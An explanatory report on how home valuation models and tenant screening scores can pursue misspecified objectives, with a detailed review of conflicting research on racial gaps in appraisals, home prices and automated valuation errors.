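# Auditing home valuation models and tenant screening scores for misspecified objectives

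## What do home valuation models and tenant screening systems do, and how can their objectives be wrong?

An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates a property's value from data on the property and on past sales. A tenant screening system gives a landlord a report, score or recommendation on a rental applicant. Both are widely used in the United States. Lenders consult AVMs when deciding on mortgages, tax assessors use them to value property for taxation, and landlords use screening reports to choose tenants.

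Developers usually judge such a system by how well it predicts a measurable quantity, such as a sale price or a missed payment. This test is sensible if the quantity is close to what the user needs to know. Otherwise, the system can predict well and still fail its purpose, and making it more accurate will not fix the problem.

### From past sales to an estimated value

The assessor for Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, is unusually open about its home valuation model and publishes the code and documentation. *model-res-avm* (Cook County Assessor's Office, 2023) describes the model's task as estimating what each home in the county would have sold for if it had sold the previous year.

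The office gathers roughly 400,000 sales records from the nine years before the assessment date. It drops outliers and sales that were not at arm's length, such as those between relatives. Each remaining record includes a price and about 100 features, such as floor area, number of bedrooms, location, flood risk and distance to transit. The office sets aside the most recent 10% of sales, fits the model to the rest, and checks its predictions against the prices it held back. Once staff are satisfied with the results, they refit the model on all the sales and apply it to about 1.1 million sold and unsold properties, as though every one had sold on January 1 of the assessment year. The office then adjusts the values, including by rounding them, typically to the nearest $1,000, as a reminder that they are estimates. Finally, it reviews the values by hand.

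The fitting itself can take several forms. Through 2018 the county relied on linear regression, which adds up contributions from each feature:

value = b₀ + b₁ × floor area + b₂ × bedrooms + …

The computer picks the weights (the b's) that bring the predicted prices closest to the actual ones. Since 2021 the Cook County Assessor's Office has used a program called LightGBM. The office's *Finding comps* explains that LightGBM builds many decision trees in succession. A decision tree sorts homes through a series of yes-or-no splits (more than 2,000 square feet or not, close to a train station or not) and assigns a number to each group at the end. Each new tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier trees, and the estimate is the sum of the numbers from all the trees. Trees capture interactions that a simple weighted sum misses, for example that an extra bathroom adds more value in one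 neighborhood than in another. But the result is harder to explain to a homeowner.

The International Association of Assessing Officers' *Standard on Automated Valuation Models* (2018) describes the same cycle of choosing a model's form, fitting it, testing it and adjusting it. It advises using at least five sales, and preferably fifteen, for every variable in the model. It also advises giving no estimate where there is too little data, as in a new luxury development that resembles few past sales.

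Commercial AVMs usually attach a measure of confidence to the value. Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, bases the confidence levels of its AVM, Home Value Explorer, on a "forecast standard deviation", the expected spread of the model's proportional errors. According to Freddie Mac's *Disclosure of HVE Valuation Data Through the LPA Feedback Certificate*, a figure up to 0.130 counts as high confidence, up to 0.200 as medium and up to 0.400 as low. These labels can mislead, because if the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, an estimate at the 0.130 limit for high confidence has only about a 56% chance of falling within 10% of the true value, and one at the 0.200 limit for medium has about a 38% chance.

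Other vendors have used letters or scores out of 100, which lenders could not compare. In April 2026 the mortgage industry's standards body, MISMO (2026), finalized a Common Confidence Score, which six providers were already using. Chrisman Commentary's *Turning Confidence into Clarity* (2026) defines it as the probability that the AVM's value lies within 10% of true market value. This is clearer than "high" or "B", but it measures only how likely the estimate is to be close to market value. A lender could have a score of 95% even when market value is the wrong quantity for the decision.

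The federal definition of an automated valuation model (AVM) covers only computerized models that mortgage originators and secondary market issuers use to determine what a consumer's main home is worth as collateral, according to six agencies' *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Secondary market issuers are firms that bundle mortgages into securities. Two of them, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, run their own AVMs. The agencies' rule applies to credit decisions, such as whether and on what terms to make a loan, but not to the monitoring of existing loans. Freddie Mac's *Home Value Explorer* (2022) describes an AVM that the company has used internally for more than twenty years to manage risk and its portfolio, and also offers to lenders and real estate professionals. Home buyers and sellers also use AVMs, mostly through free estimates on property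 websites.

An appraisal is a licensed person's opinion of a home's market value. The appraiser normally knows the price the buyer and seller have agreed on, and can consider things that no database records. An automated valuation model (AVM) produces an estimate in seconds from data collected earlier. In Cook County, assessment staff see only the outside of buildings, and more than 98% of properties have the same entry for condition, so the county's model leaves condition out. The assessors' association regards the output of an AVM that meets its standard as a kind of appraisal, but in mortgage lending the word generally refers only to a licensed person's opinion.

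### From a rental application to a decision

Tenant screening starts when a landlord or property manager enters an applicant's details into a screening company's system. The company searches its databases for records that appear to belong to that person. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reports can include credit history, civil records such as eviction cases, criminal records, and proprietary risk scores on which many landlords base their decision. The CFPB's *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* draws on public information about 17 companies, in an industry of a few large firms and hundreds of small ones.

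Tenant screening products use the matched records in different ways. A statistical score resembles an AVM. The developer fits a model to past cases, the model turns a new applicant's records into a number, and the landlord compares that number with a cutoff. A rule-based filter checks whether the applicant has a type of record the landlord has chosen to flag, without making a prediction.

The results of CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's criminal record filter, depend heavily on the landlord's settings. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described the system in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). It draws on records from more than 800 jurisdictions. The landlord selects the types of offense, their severity and outcome (such as a felony conviction or a lesser charge that didn't lead to a conviction), and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges.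 If a record matches, the system returns a report. The landlord can let on-site staff see the full details or only a notice that the search found records. The report also contains a "lease decision", which the system derives from the landlord's criteria and the applicant's credit score and criminal history. The landlord can still approve the applicant regardless of that decision.

Industry and advocacy groups disagree about how freely landlords make that choice. CDIA, the trade association for consumer reporting companies, states in its *Response to Tenant Screening RFI* (2023) that its members do not set eligibility criteria. It describes some landlords who apply rules of thumb, such as a ratio of rent to income, and others who prefer a statistically validated score. The advocacy group Upturn argues in its *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening* that companies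 design and market their products so that landlords will rely on the companies' conclusions. The CoreLogic record partly supports both positions. The property manager had chosen the CrimSAFE settings itself, but its leasing agent passed on a denial without access to the underlying record.

### Goals, targets and loss functions

To judge such a system, one has to distinguish its stated goal, which is the purpose its developer or user says it serves, from its target, which is the measurable quantity the model is built to predict. In Cook County, the assessor's stated duty is to value property in a "fair, accurate, and transparent way", while the model's target is sale price. Predicting sale price well largely makes the valuations accurate, but whether they are fair depends on which homes the model misvalues.

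A loss function is the rule that sets how much each size and kind of error counts when a computer fits a model. Squared error is a common choice:

loss = average of (predicted price − actual price)²

Cook County compared candidate models by the square root of this average, called the root mean squared error. Because the errors are squared, one error of $100,000 counts as much as a hundred errors of $10,000. Squaring also treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size alike.

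A specification failure is a gap between the stated goal and what the system is built, scored or configured to do, which better prediction of the same target would not close. (Assessors use "model specification" more narrowly, for the choice of variables and mathematical form.) If a model would still not serve the user's purpose even if it predicted its target perfectly for every case it was fitted and tested on, the specification is at fault. A filter has no statistical target, but similar reasoning applies to its settings. If a landlord who wants safe buildings sets a 99-year lookback, the filter treats a conviction from an applicant's youth like one from last year, even when the court records are complete.

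Such failures take at least five forms, and one system can have several of them.

A screening model's target may be the wrong quantity. A landlord wants tenants who will pay the rent, but developers fit general credit scores to predict whether borrowers will fall behind on their debts. Many people who miss credit card payments pay their rent every month, because losing a home is worse than losing a card. A landlord who relied on a flawless forecast of card delinquency would still turn some of these people away.

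Sometimes outcomes exist only for accepted cases, a problem statisticians call selective labels. A landlord never finds out how a rejected applicant would have behaved as a tenant. If landlords have for years refused everyone with an eviction filing, their data contain almost no such tenants, and a model can fit the accepted tenants perfectly with almost no evidence about the people it will be used to reject. Valuation models have a milder version of this problem, since prices exist only for homes that sold. The Cook County Assessor's Office tests whether recorded features predict which homes sell, but concedes that the test cannot rule out differences in features it does not record, such as fresh paint or new kitchens, which sold homes may have.

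A loss function can weight errors in a way that does not match their consequences. Squared error in dollars, for example, counts a $30,000 error the same on a $150,000 home as on a $1.5 million home, even though it changes the first owner's property tax bill by 20% and the second's by 2%. Fitting a model this way does little to limit percentage errors on cheap homes. If the model tends to overvalue those homes, assessments become regressive, meaning that owners of cheaper homes pay a higher effective tax rate. Cook County supplements squared error with ratio studies, which assessors use to check for uneven treatment across price levels.

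A sound model can be used for a decision it wasn't built for. The Cook County model estimates what a home would have sold for on January 1, but a buyer making an offer in November needs to know what the home is worth now. If the market has risen 8% since January, even an error-free assessment is about 7% below the November price. This gap comes from using the estimate for the wrong purpose, so the assessor could not close it by predicting January prices more accurately.

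Finally, the design may leave out a fact or constraint that the purpose depends on. A housing voucher is a public subsidy that pays part of a tenant's rent directly to the landlord. A score that predicts how applicants handle their own debts does not account for this payment, although it greatly reduces the rent the landlord has to collect from the tenant. This omission was central to the lawsuit over the SafeRent Score. Constraints can be added after the model makes its predictions. For example, Cook County wants identical townhouses in the same complex to have identical values. Its tree-based model does not guarantee this, so staff replace the individual predictions with the average for the complex.

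### Other reasons for a bad result

Many housing errors have simpler causes than a misspecified objective. A screening company may attach a stranger's criminal record to an applicant with the same name, which is an input error that better matching would fix. Other errors are ordinary inaccuracy. Cook County lacks usable data on condition, so its model is likely to overvalue a run-down mansion in a good location. Condition affects sale price, which is the model's target, so adding it would improve the prediction. The missing voucher is a different kind of omission, because a voucher has no bearing on how someone repaid past credit card debt, and predicting that debt better would not bring the voucher into the score. If the target were instead the total rent that a landlord receives, a missing voucher field would be ordinary inaccuracy too. Classifying an error therefore requires knowing the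 target, which vendors of proprietary scores often do not disclose.

Intentional discrimination is a different problem from a misspecified objective. If a landlord picks a screening criterion to keep out a racial group, the system may do exactly what the landlord wants, but that purpose is unlawful.

### Disparate impact and what a disparity can prove

US housing law also reaches some harm that nobody intended. Disparate impact is a policy's unjustified disproportionate harm to a protected group, whatever the motive. The Supreme Court recognized such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and courts examine them in three steps, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit set out again in February 2026:

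1. The plaintiff must show that the challenged practice caused, or predictably will cause, a disproportionate effect on a protected group.
2. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

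The rules around this test are changing. In January 2026, the US housing department proposed removing its disparate impact regulation (Federal Register, 2026). In April, the CFPB dropped disparate impact under the main federal law against credit discrimination, according to *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

At step one, the Second Circuit requires a direct relation between the practice and the harm. It quoted decisions from other appeals courts under which a statistical disparity is not enough without proof that the challenged policy, rather than some other factor, caused it. The claim against CoreLogic failed at this step because the judges found that the landlord's own choices had led to the denial. They therefore did not have to decide whether the criminal record filter served a legitimate purpose or whether a better filter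 existed.

Similarly, a disparity does not by itself show a specification failure. Suppose a score rejects 40% of applicants from one group and 25% from another. The score could have the right target and still produce these figures if the groups differ in how often they fall behind on rent. Bad record matching or a landlord's separate income rule could also inflate the 40% figure. Or the score may predict card debt instead of missed rent, and one group may have thinner credit histories or hold more vouchers. Only this last explanation involves a wrong objective. The disparity is still a good reason to look for one, because a badly chosen target tends to do the most harm to people for whom it differs most from the real purpose, and those people are often unevenly spread across groups.

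A comparison between groups can also miss a misspecified objective. The January valuation that misleads a November buyer may be equally misleading in every neighborhood, in which case the comparison would show no difference.

Step three comes closest to testing the objective because the parties must name the interest at stake and compare other ways of serving it. If a score built on rent payments met the landlord's need as well as one built on card debt, with a smaller gap between groups, it would be a less discriminatory alternative and would suggest that the original target was poorly chosen. But a less discriminatory alternative can also exist when the original target is correct, because two models with the same target can be equally accurate overall and still reject different people.

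## What do studies of racial gaps in appraisals and home prices measure?

Research on race and US home values measures two gaps that public debate often confuses. The appraisal gap is the difference in how often appraisals fall below the contract price, which is the price the buyer and seller have agreed on. This happens more often in Black and Latino neighborhoods than in White ones. The price gap is the difference in what homes sell for, with homes in majority-Black neighborhoods selling for less than apparently similar homes elsewhere. If appraisers confirmed every contract price, the appraisal gap would disappear but most of the price gap would remain.

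A study that uses appraisals can still measure the price gap. *Appraised* (Howell and Korver-Glenn, 2022) found that appraisers valued homes in White neighborhoods $371,000 higher than similar homes in communities of color. This is a difference between homes, and it would exist even if every appraisal matched the contract price. A National Association of Real Estate Brokers study, reported in The Dallas Examiner, measured the price gap and the appraisal gap separately and found that the appraisal gap had narrowed somewhat.

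### Appraisals below the contract price

A lender orders an appraisal once the buyer and seller have a contract, and must base the loan on the appraised value or the contract price, whichever is lower. Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues (2024) describe this rule in *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods*, a working paper from the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $300,000, with $30,000 down and a 90% loan. If the appraisal is $285,000, a 90% loan is only $256,500, and the buyer must put down $43,500, renegotiate or give up the purchase. An appraisal above $300,000 would have changed almost nothing. Researchers therefore focus on "low appraisals", those below the contract price.

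Freddie Mac drew attention to racial gaps in appraisals in 2021 with a note on more than 12 million purchase appraisals from 2015 to 2020. It grouped them by census tract, an area of roughly 5,000 people that researchers treat as a neighborhood. In majority-White tracts, 7.4% of appraisals fell below the contract price, compared with 12.5% in majority-Black tracts and 15.4% in majority-Latino tracts. Peter (2022), a researcher at the think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI), reproduced these figures in his congressional testimony, *Faulty Evidence and Misdiagnosed Solutions*.

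The figures are raw rates. Freddie Mac's researchers said the pattern persisted after they controlled for the property, the neighborhood and the appraiser, but *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods*, from the think tank Brookings, notes that they did not publish those results. Brookings also thought the comparison understated the gap, because a tract that is 60% White counts as White although its racial makeup is close to the whole country's.

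Peter objects that raw rates are weak evidence about appraisers. He and his colleague Edward Pinto assembled 4.9 million appraisals that showed a similar pattern, then added controls in stages. When they controlled only for metropolitan area and year, low appraisals were 5.4 percentage points more common in Black tracts than in White ones. The gap fell to 0.8 points when they also controlled for residents' credit scores, the share of home loans with a single adult borrower, and the share insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which backs loans with small down payments. Further controls, including the home's condition and local price growth, reduced it to about zero. The gap for Latino tracts shrank less, from 7.8 points to 4.6. Peter suggests that inexperienced buyers with FHA loans tend to bid too much, and a low appraisal protects them by giving them grounds to renegotiate.

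Other studies with many controls still find a gap. *Mind the Appraisal Gap* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Freddie Mac's 2022 follow-up, which used a statistical model, found a gap of 2.4 percentage points in Black tracts and 2.9 in Hispanic tracts. Jackson, who works at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, presented his own estimates at the American Economic Association's 2025 meeting. He matched appraisals from mid-2018 to the end of 2020 to mortgage records that give the borrower's race. He controlled for 61 property characteristics and for tract features such as income, housing turnover and the FHA share. Low appraisals were 1.7 points more common in tracts where minorities are the majority, a difference equal to about 18% of the average rate. The difference was 4.3 points between tracts that are at least 80% minority and tracts that are at most 20% minority.

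Since Jackson controlled for the FHA share, overbidding by FHA buyers probably does not explain the whole gap. But he grouped Black, Latino and Asian residents together, and Peter's figures still leave a sizable gap in Latino tracts, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

Grodzicki and colleagues looked at Black neighborhoods specifically, using 7.5 million appraisals from 2015 to 2019. Their data include appraisals for purchases that later fell through, which matters because a low appraisal can itself sink a purchase. An anonymous identifier for each appraiser let them compare the same person's work in different places. In simplified form, their model is:

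chance of a low appraisal = β × Black share of residents + controls

Both the chance and the share are in percentage points. Without controls, β was 0.107, so a tract that is half Black would have a low-appraisal rate about 5.4 points higher than one with no Black residents. With controls for the property, the comparable sales, the appraiser, the neighborhood and the market, β fell to 0.038 and the gap to 1.9 points. Since the average rate was 8.3%, a low appraisal was still at least 23% more likely in a majority-Black tract.

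If lenders tend to send stricter appraisers to Black neighborhoods, sellers there are worse off even when each appraiser treats every neighborhood alike. Controlling for the appraiser removes this effect from the estimate. Differences among appraisers accounted for more than a quarter of the drop in β, and differences among neighborhoods accounted for about half.

Appraisers also know things that the data do not record, such as a recent change on a street. To address this, Grodzicki and colleagues used an instrumental variable design, re-estimating the effect from only the part of today's Black share that the 1970 census predicts. β fell to 0.022, meaning a low appraisal is about 13% more likely in a half-Black tract. The method assumes that a tract's 1970 population affects today's appraisals only through today's population. If decades of underinvestment still affect homes there in ways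 the controls miss, the estimate will include those effects too.

The effect largely disappeared when appraisers had worked in the tract before, or when there had been many recent appraisals there. General experience made little difference. Grodzicki and colleagues take this as a sign that appraisers rely on a neighborhood's racial makeup when they lack local information, rather than acting on dislike, though they call the evidence cursory. Jackson's results only partly fit this explanation. In-state appraisers gave fewer low appraisals in mostly White tracts, but their appraisals still showed a gap between those tracts and majority-minority ones. Minority appraisers also gave more low appraisals than White appraisers did, especially to Black and Hispanic borrowers, so White appraisers' hostility alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

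Jackson also separated the borrower's race from the neighborhood's racial makeup. Black and Hispanic buyers were more likely than White buyers to get a low appraisal in majority-minority tracts, but less likely elsewhere. A low appraisal more than doubled the chance of a loan denial, adding 5.6 percentage points for Black applicants and 3.9 for White applicants. So even if low appraisals help some buyers bargain, as Peter argues, they do not help all buyers equally.

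### Is the contract price the true value?

All these studies measure appraisals against the contract price. This treats the contract price as the home's "true value", an assumption Jackson states openly and considers reasonable when willing buyers and sellers negotiate in an open market. But an appraisal $10,000 below the contract price looks the same in the data whether the appraiser undervalued the home or the buyer overpaid. For this and other reasons, Jackson warns against reading his results as evidence of discrimination.

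There is some evidence on overpayment. Brookings reports that Freddie Mac's researchers found no meaningful racial difference in the purchase prices of recently sold homes after adjusting for the homes' qualities. Peter cites FHFA research in which first-time buyers overpaid by about 1%. An overpayment of that size could put a borderline appraisal below the contract price, but the average low appraisal in the FHFA data is nearly 5% below it. Sellers' rebates also make the contract price higher than what the buyer actually pays, so a $300,000 contract with $6,000 back to the buyer is really a $294,000 sale. Jackson subtracts such rebates from the price, while Freddie Mac excluded contracts with rebates above 3%.

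Studies of refinancing avoid the problem because there is no contract price, but researchers then need another benchmark, often an AVM. Jackson cites work by Ambrose and colleagues in which appraisals of Black- and Hispanic-owned homes were systematically low relative to AVM estimates. Peter, whose study covered more than 240,000 loans, concludes that racial bias in refinancing appraisals is "uncommon and not systemic". AVM errors can vary by neighborhood, so an AVM is not a neutral benchmark either.

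Professional standards require appraisers to know the contract price, and appraisers reported knowing it in more than 99% of the appraisals in the FHFA data. Of all these appraisals, 28.6% matched the price exactly, 63.1% were above it and only 8.3% were below it. Independent estimates would rarely match a negotiated price to the dollar, and far more of them would probably fall below it.

Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016), in *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, tested whether knowing the contract price causes this. They compared two appraisals of each of 8,533 foreclosed homes, done by different appraisers within six months of each other, with no alterations in between. Fannie Mae hired the first appraiser to help market the home, before there was a contract. The second worked for a buyer's lender and knew the contract price. After adjustment for changes in local prices, the second appraisal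 averaged 4.2% higher than the first. In the published version, Eriksen and colleagues give a range of 4.2% to 8.3% and report that appraisers who knew the contract price were more than twice as likely to value the home at or above it.

The method allows this at several steps. An appraiser picks recent sales of similar homes, adjusts their prices for differences such as an extra bathroom, and weighs the adjusted prices to reach one value. Suppose the adjusted prices of three comparable sales are $290,000, $300,000 and $312,000, and the contract price is $305,000. Equal weights give about $300,700, which is below the contract price. Giving the most expensive sale 60% of the weight and the others 20% each gives $305,200, which confirms the contract price. Eriksen and colleagues found that appraisers who knew the contract price chose more expensive comparables, adjusted them upward more, and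 put more weight on the higher ones when an equal-weighted average would have been below the contract price. They saw the same patterns in 3.75 million ordinary purchase appraisals, so the behavior is not limited to foreclosures. According to *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Appraisal Bias* (2018), a Fannie Mae research summary, unequal weighting alone brings an additional 23% of appraisals up to at least the contract price.

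Appraisers have reasons to confirm the purchase price. It takes less effort than justifying a lower one, and a low appraisal can end a sale that everyone else wants. Until 2009, lenders could pick appraisers directly and stop hiring those who came in low. Reforms that year made appraisers more independent of lenders, and the share of appraisals at or above the purchase price fell from 98% in 2007 to about 94%, before gradually rising again. In *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals*, Calem, Kenney and colleagues (2018) found that exact matches were more common at the loan-to-value thresholds above which mortgage insurance costs more, and that appraisals were less informative about default risk than automated valuation models.

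If appraisers routinely raise their valuations to reach the contract price, a low appraisal is one they did not raise, or could not raise enough. The racial gap in low appraisals might then arise because appraisers undervalue homes in Black neighborhoods or because they help sellers in White neighborhoods more. Either would be unequal treatment, but in the second case the low appraisals could be the more accurate ones. Closing the gap is not enough either, because an appraiser who copied every contract price would show no racial gap but would give the lender no information beyond that price.

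### Prices of similar homes in different neighborhoods

Research on the price gap compares homes with each other. In 2018 Brookings researchers found that median home values in majority-Black tracts were 55% lower than in White tracts. After they controlled for 23 housing and neighborhood features, including the number of rooms, the age of homes, school test scores, commuting times and nearby shops, values were 23% lower in a tract where half the residents were Black than in one with no Black residents. A later Brookings study, *How racial bias in appraisals affects the devaluation of homes*, repeated the analysis on data from 2016 to 2020. The gap was 23% in owners' estimates of value and 21% in sale prices per square foot.

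The regression estimates how much of the difference in values is associated with the Black share of residents after adjusting for the 23 controls. Calling all of it racial bias requires assuming that the controls capture everything else buyers care about that differs between Black and White neighborhoods.

Pinto and Peter of AEI challenged that assumption. In March 2021 they compared tracts with similar incomes and found a gap of 16%. When they also kept only one of Brookings' controls, the share of households headed by single mothers, the gap fell to 9%. Brookings replied that these figures left out tracts with incomes below 70% or above 110% of the metropolitan median, and so ignored many poor Black neighborhoods and rich White ones. With those tracts restored and Brookings' full set of controls, the gap was at least 14% in every income band.

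Pinto and Peter then replaced their critique with one that kept all 23 controls and added others, using Brookings' own data and code. Peter's testimony gives these results for a half-Black tract compared with one that has no Black residents:

| Added to Brookings' 23 controls | Gap in census home values | Gap in Zillow list prices per square foot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.3% | 21.8% |
| Share of home loans with one adult borrower | 13.7% | 14.6% |
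| Average credit score of residents | 12.8% | 5.1% |
| Both | 7.6% | 1.9%, not statistically distinguishable from zero |
| Income bands, middle-income tracts only | 15.8% | not given |

With more detailed credit data, the gap in list prices all but disappeared even without the single-borrower control.

Each choice of controls assumes something about how prices and residents are connected. Peter treats credit scores as a proxy for features that no database records well, such as deferred maintenance, noise or a view. In Jacksonville, Florida, for example, 80% of the tracts with almost no Black residents are at or near the water, and none of Brookings' controls measures that. If credit scores mainly reflect such differences, controlling for the scores makes the comparison fairer.

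But low home prices can also lower a neighborhood's average credit score. Pinto and Peter themselves write that poorer households "end up in less expensive neighborhoods". If bias among buyers lowers prices in a neighborhood, households with weaker credit will move there because they can afford it, and controlling for credit will then hide part of the effect of bias. Discrimination in jobs and lending can also reduce home values by lowering residents' credit scores. Controlling for credit removes that effect from the estimate, which makes sense for isolating how buyers treat two otherwise equal neighborhoods today, but not for measuring the full effect of discrimination on home values.

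The single-borrower share raises a similar problem. Brookings pointed out that 70% of approved Black applicants borrow alone, compared with 50% of White applicants, so the variable partly measures race. Pinto and Peter answered that the share of single mothers, one of Brookings' original controls, is just as closely correlated with race, and that regression is meant to separate such overlapping factors. Regression can separate them statistically, but it can't establish whether the added variable causes low prices or results from them. Restricting the sample to middle-income tracts makes the neighborhoods more alike but answers a narrower question, since the median majority-Black tract's income is only 58% of the metropolitan median.

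Brookings ran its own alternative analyses, with measures of income, education, wealth and borrowing, and found gaps of 15% to 29%. It objected to the credit score because the formula is proprietary. Peter responded that such scores do not use race, and that a Federal Reserve study had found they do not act as substitutes for race.

AEI's other main argument comes from neighborhoods that are at least 97.5% White. There, after Brookings' 23 controls, home values were still about 34% lower in tracts with incomes at 75% of the metropolitan median than in tracts at 200%, so the controls miss a good deal that goes along with income. American Banker's *In debate over appraisal bias, rival researchers clash over key data* quotes Peter as concluding that the cause of the price gap "cannot be race". The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because a large income effect in White neighborhoods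 shows only that income could explain the gap elsewhere. In its reply, Brookings no longer insisted that the gap was 23%, but it still held that some form of racial discrimination was the best available explanation.

Brookings estimates that appraisal bias explains only 9% to 19% of the price gap, and that homes in majority-Black neighborhoods would sell for about 20% less even without that bias. Both estimates assume that Brookings measured the price gap correctly. Its evidence of appraisal bias is also open to question. Brookings calculates that the median appraisal in majority-Black tracts is 15% lower than sale prices would predict, but in Peter's data, 83% of appraisals in such tracts are within 5% of the contract price. Brookings did not have individual contract prices and used median sale prices from the brokerage Redfin, which may cover a different mix of homes.

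### What a model trained on sale prices can tell

For a lender, sale price is close to the right target. If the borrower defaults, the lender will have to sell the home, and if buyers pay less for homes in Black neighborhoods, for whatever reason, the lender will receive less. Ideally, the lender would know what other buyers would pay, possibly years later and in a hurried sale. The contract price on the loan application doesn't quite measure this, because it is one buyer's bid and may be too high.

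The same model is wrong if it is used to estimate what a home would sell for without discrimination. Suppose a home in a majority-Black neighborhood sells for $240,000 and an AVM predicts that price with zero error. If discrimination causes the whole 23% gap that Brookings first estimated, the home would otherwise have sold for about $312,000. The difference of roughly $72,000 is a specification failure if someone presents the AVM's estimate as the home's value in a fair market. Leaving race out of the model does not help, because location and nearby sale prices already reflect the discount.

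Appraisals also affect the sale prices that an AVM learns from. According to research that Peter cites, the chance that buyer and seller renegotiate the price downward rises to about 56% after a low appraisal, and to 80% when the shortfall is 7% to 8%. Brookings notes that some sellers may also accept a lower price from the start because they expect a low appraisal. The reduced price then enters the sales records, which later appraisers and models use as evidence of value. An AVM trained on sales rather than appraisals can therefore still absorb some effects of appraisers' judgments, even though it doesn't copy those judgments directly.

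A developer who wanted to predict the nondiscriminatory price would have no examples to train on, because nobody observes that price. The developer would have to estimate it with a regression like those of Brookings and AEI, which disagree about what to control for. Depending on the controls, the estimate for the $240,000 home could be anywhere from about $240,000 to $312,000.

Using the higher figure in lending could also hurt the people it was meant to help. If a lender refinanced the home for 80% of $312,000, the owner would owe about $250,000 on a home that would sell for $240,000. An owner who then had to move could not repay the full loan from the sale.

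## Do valuation models make larger errors in majority-Black neighborhoods?

An automated valuation model (AVM) can predict sale prices well across a city and still make larger errors in some neighborhoods than in others. Researchers at the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, found that errors were larger in majority-Black neighborhoods than in majority-White ones as a percentage of the sale price, but not in dollars. Veros, which sells an AVM to lenders, found no link between the racial makeup of Chicago ZIP codes and its model's typical error. But in Veros's own figures, overvaluations of 15% or more were more common in ZIP codes with more Black residents. These tests treat the sale price as correct, so they cannot detect discrimination that has already lowered it.

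### Signed, absolute and percentage error

Researchers can describe the gap between an estimate and a sale price in several ways:

signed error = estimate − sale price

absolute error = signed error without its plus or minus sign

percentage error = absolute error ÷ sale price × 100

The average signed error shows whether a model tends to overvalue or undervalue homes. If it overvalues one home by $30,000 and undervalues another by $30,000, the average signed error is zero, but the average absolute error is $30,000.

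Percentage error is the error divided by the home's price, so a $15,000 error is 15% on a $100,000 home and 5% on a $300,000 home. The percentage usually matters more to a lender, because lenders set loan limits as a share of value. If a lender offers 90% of the estimated value and the AVM overvalues the home by 5%, the loan is 94.5% of what the home would sell for. If the AVM overvalues the home by 15%, the loan is 103.5% of the sale price, and selling the home would not repay the loan in full.

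Overvaluations can also produce percentage errors of any size, while undervaluations can never exceed 100% of the sale price. If a model values a run-down house at $100,000 and it sells for $40,000, the error is 150%. A few such sales can pull the average error far above the median (the middle value). If four homes have errors of 3% and a fifth has an error of 138%, the median is 3% and the average is 30%.

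### The Urban Institute's comparisons

In December 2020, Michael Neal, Sarah Strochak, Linna Zhu and Caitlin Young of the Urban Institute compared AVM estimates with sale prices in the Atlanta, Memphis and Washington areas. Mortgage Professional America's *Exhaustive study yielded no racial or ethnic bias, officials assert* reports that they found no systematic undervaluation in majority-Black or majority-White neighborhoods. The average dollar error was larger in majority-White neighborhoods.

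Brown and Engler (2023) found in *Governing the Ascendancy of Automated Valuation Models*, a Brookings report, that the percentage error was about twice as large in majority-Black neighborhoods. It also fluctuated more over time. A smaller dollar error can be a larger percentage error when home prices are lower. For instance, an average error of $40,000 on $400,000 homes is 10%, while $30,000 on $150,000 homes is 20%.

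After the researchers controlled for differences in the properties, neighborhood conditions and turnover, a neighborhood's majority race still helped predict the percentage error. But AVMs have historically lacked data on a home's condition, as the Urban Institute team acknowledged in comments that The MReport quotes. If homes in majority-Black neighborhoods were more often in poor repair, that alone might have explained the remaining gap.

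A 2022 Urban Institute study of Atlanta and Memphis tested this explanation. Neal, Zhu, Young and Judah Axelrod combined property records and census data with information from Cape Analytics, a company that produces condition data for valuation models. After they controlled for poorer condition, the percentage error was still as much as 5 points higher in majority-Black areas, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*. So condition, at least as the data recorded it, did not account for the whole gap. This control compares errors for homes in similar condition, but it does not show how much the errors would shrink if the AVM itself had the condition data.

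The Urban Institute researchers also found that AVMs built with machine learning were becoming more accurate but still produced disparities. Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily narrow the relative gap between neighborhoods. For example, if errors fell from 20% to 15% in Black neighborhoods and from 10% to 6% in White ones, errors in Black neighborhoods would go from twice as large as those in White neighborhoods to two and a half times as large.

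### Historical redlining and today's errors

In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, used racially biased assessments to grade neighborhoods in more than 200 cities by how risky they seemed to lenders. It colored the lowest grade, "hazardous", red on its maps. Lenders made it very hard for residents of those areas to get mortgages, a practice now known as redlining.

In *To Err Is Automated*, Neal, Perry and Zhu overlaid these maps on 2018 home sales in Atlanta. Of the sales in areas once graded hazardous, 76.9% were in neighborhoods that are now majority-Black. The percentage error of the AVM estimates was 43.1% in redlined majority-Black neighborhoods, 31.1% in all majority-Black neighborhoods and 12.5% in majority-White ones.

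Redlining could raise the percentage error in two ways. By holding down home prices, it could make the same dollar error a larger percentage. It could also make homes harder to value at any given price, for example by leaving renovated and neglected houses side by side. Neal and colleagues separated these effects with a two-stage analysis, which in simplified form is:

Stage 1: home price = a × redlined + b × majority-Black + other factors

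Stage 2: percentage error = c × redlined + d × home price + other factors

Stage 1 estimates how much lower prices are in redlined areas. Stage 2 compares errors at the same price, so c leaves out the part of redlining's effect that comes from lower prices.

In the first stage, prices were 49.3% lower in redlined areas and 64.2% lower in majority-Black neighborhoods than in majority-White ones, with other factors held constant. In the second stage, the error was 5.7 percentage points higher in redlined areas, which is an extra error of $8,453 on a home that sells for $148,296.

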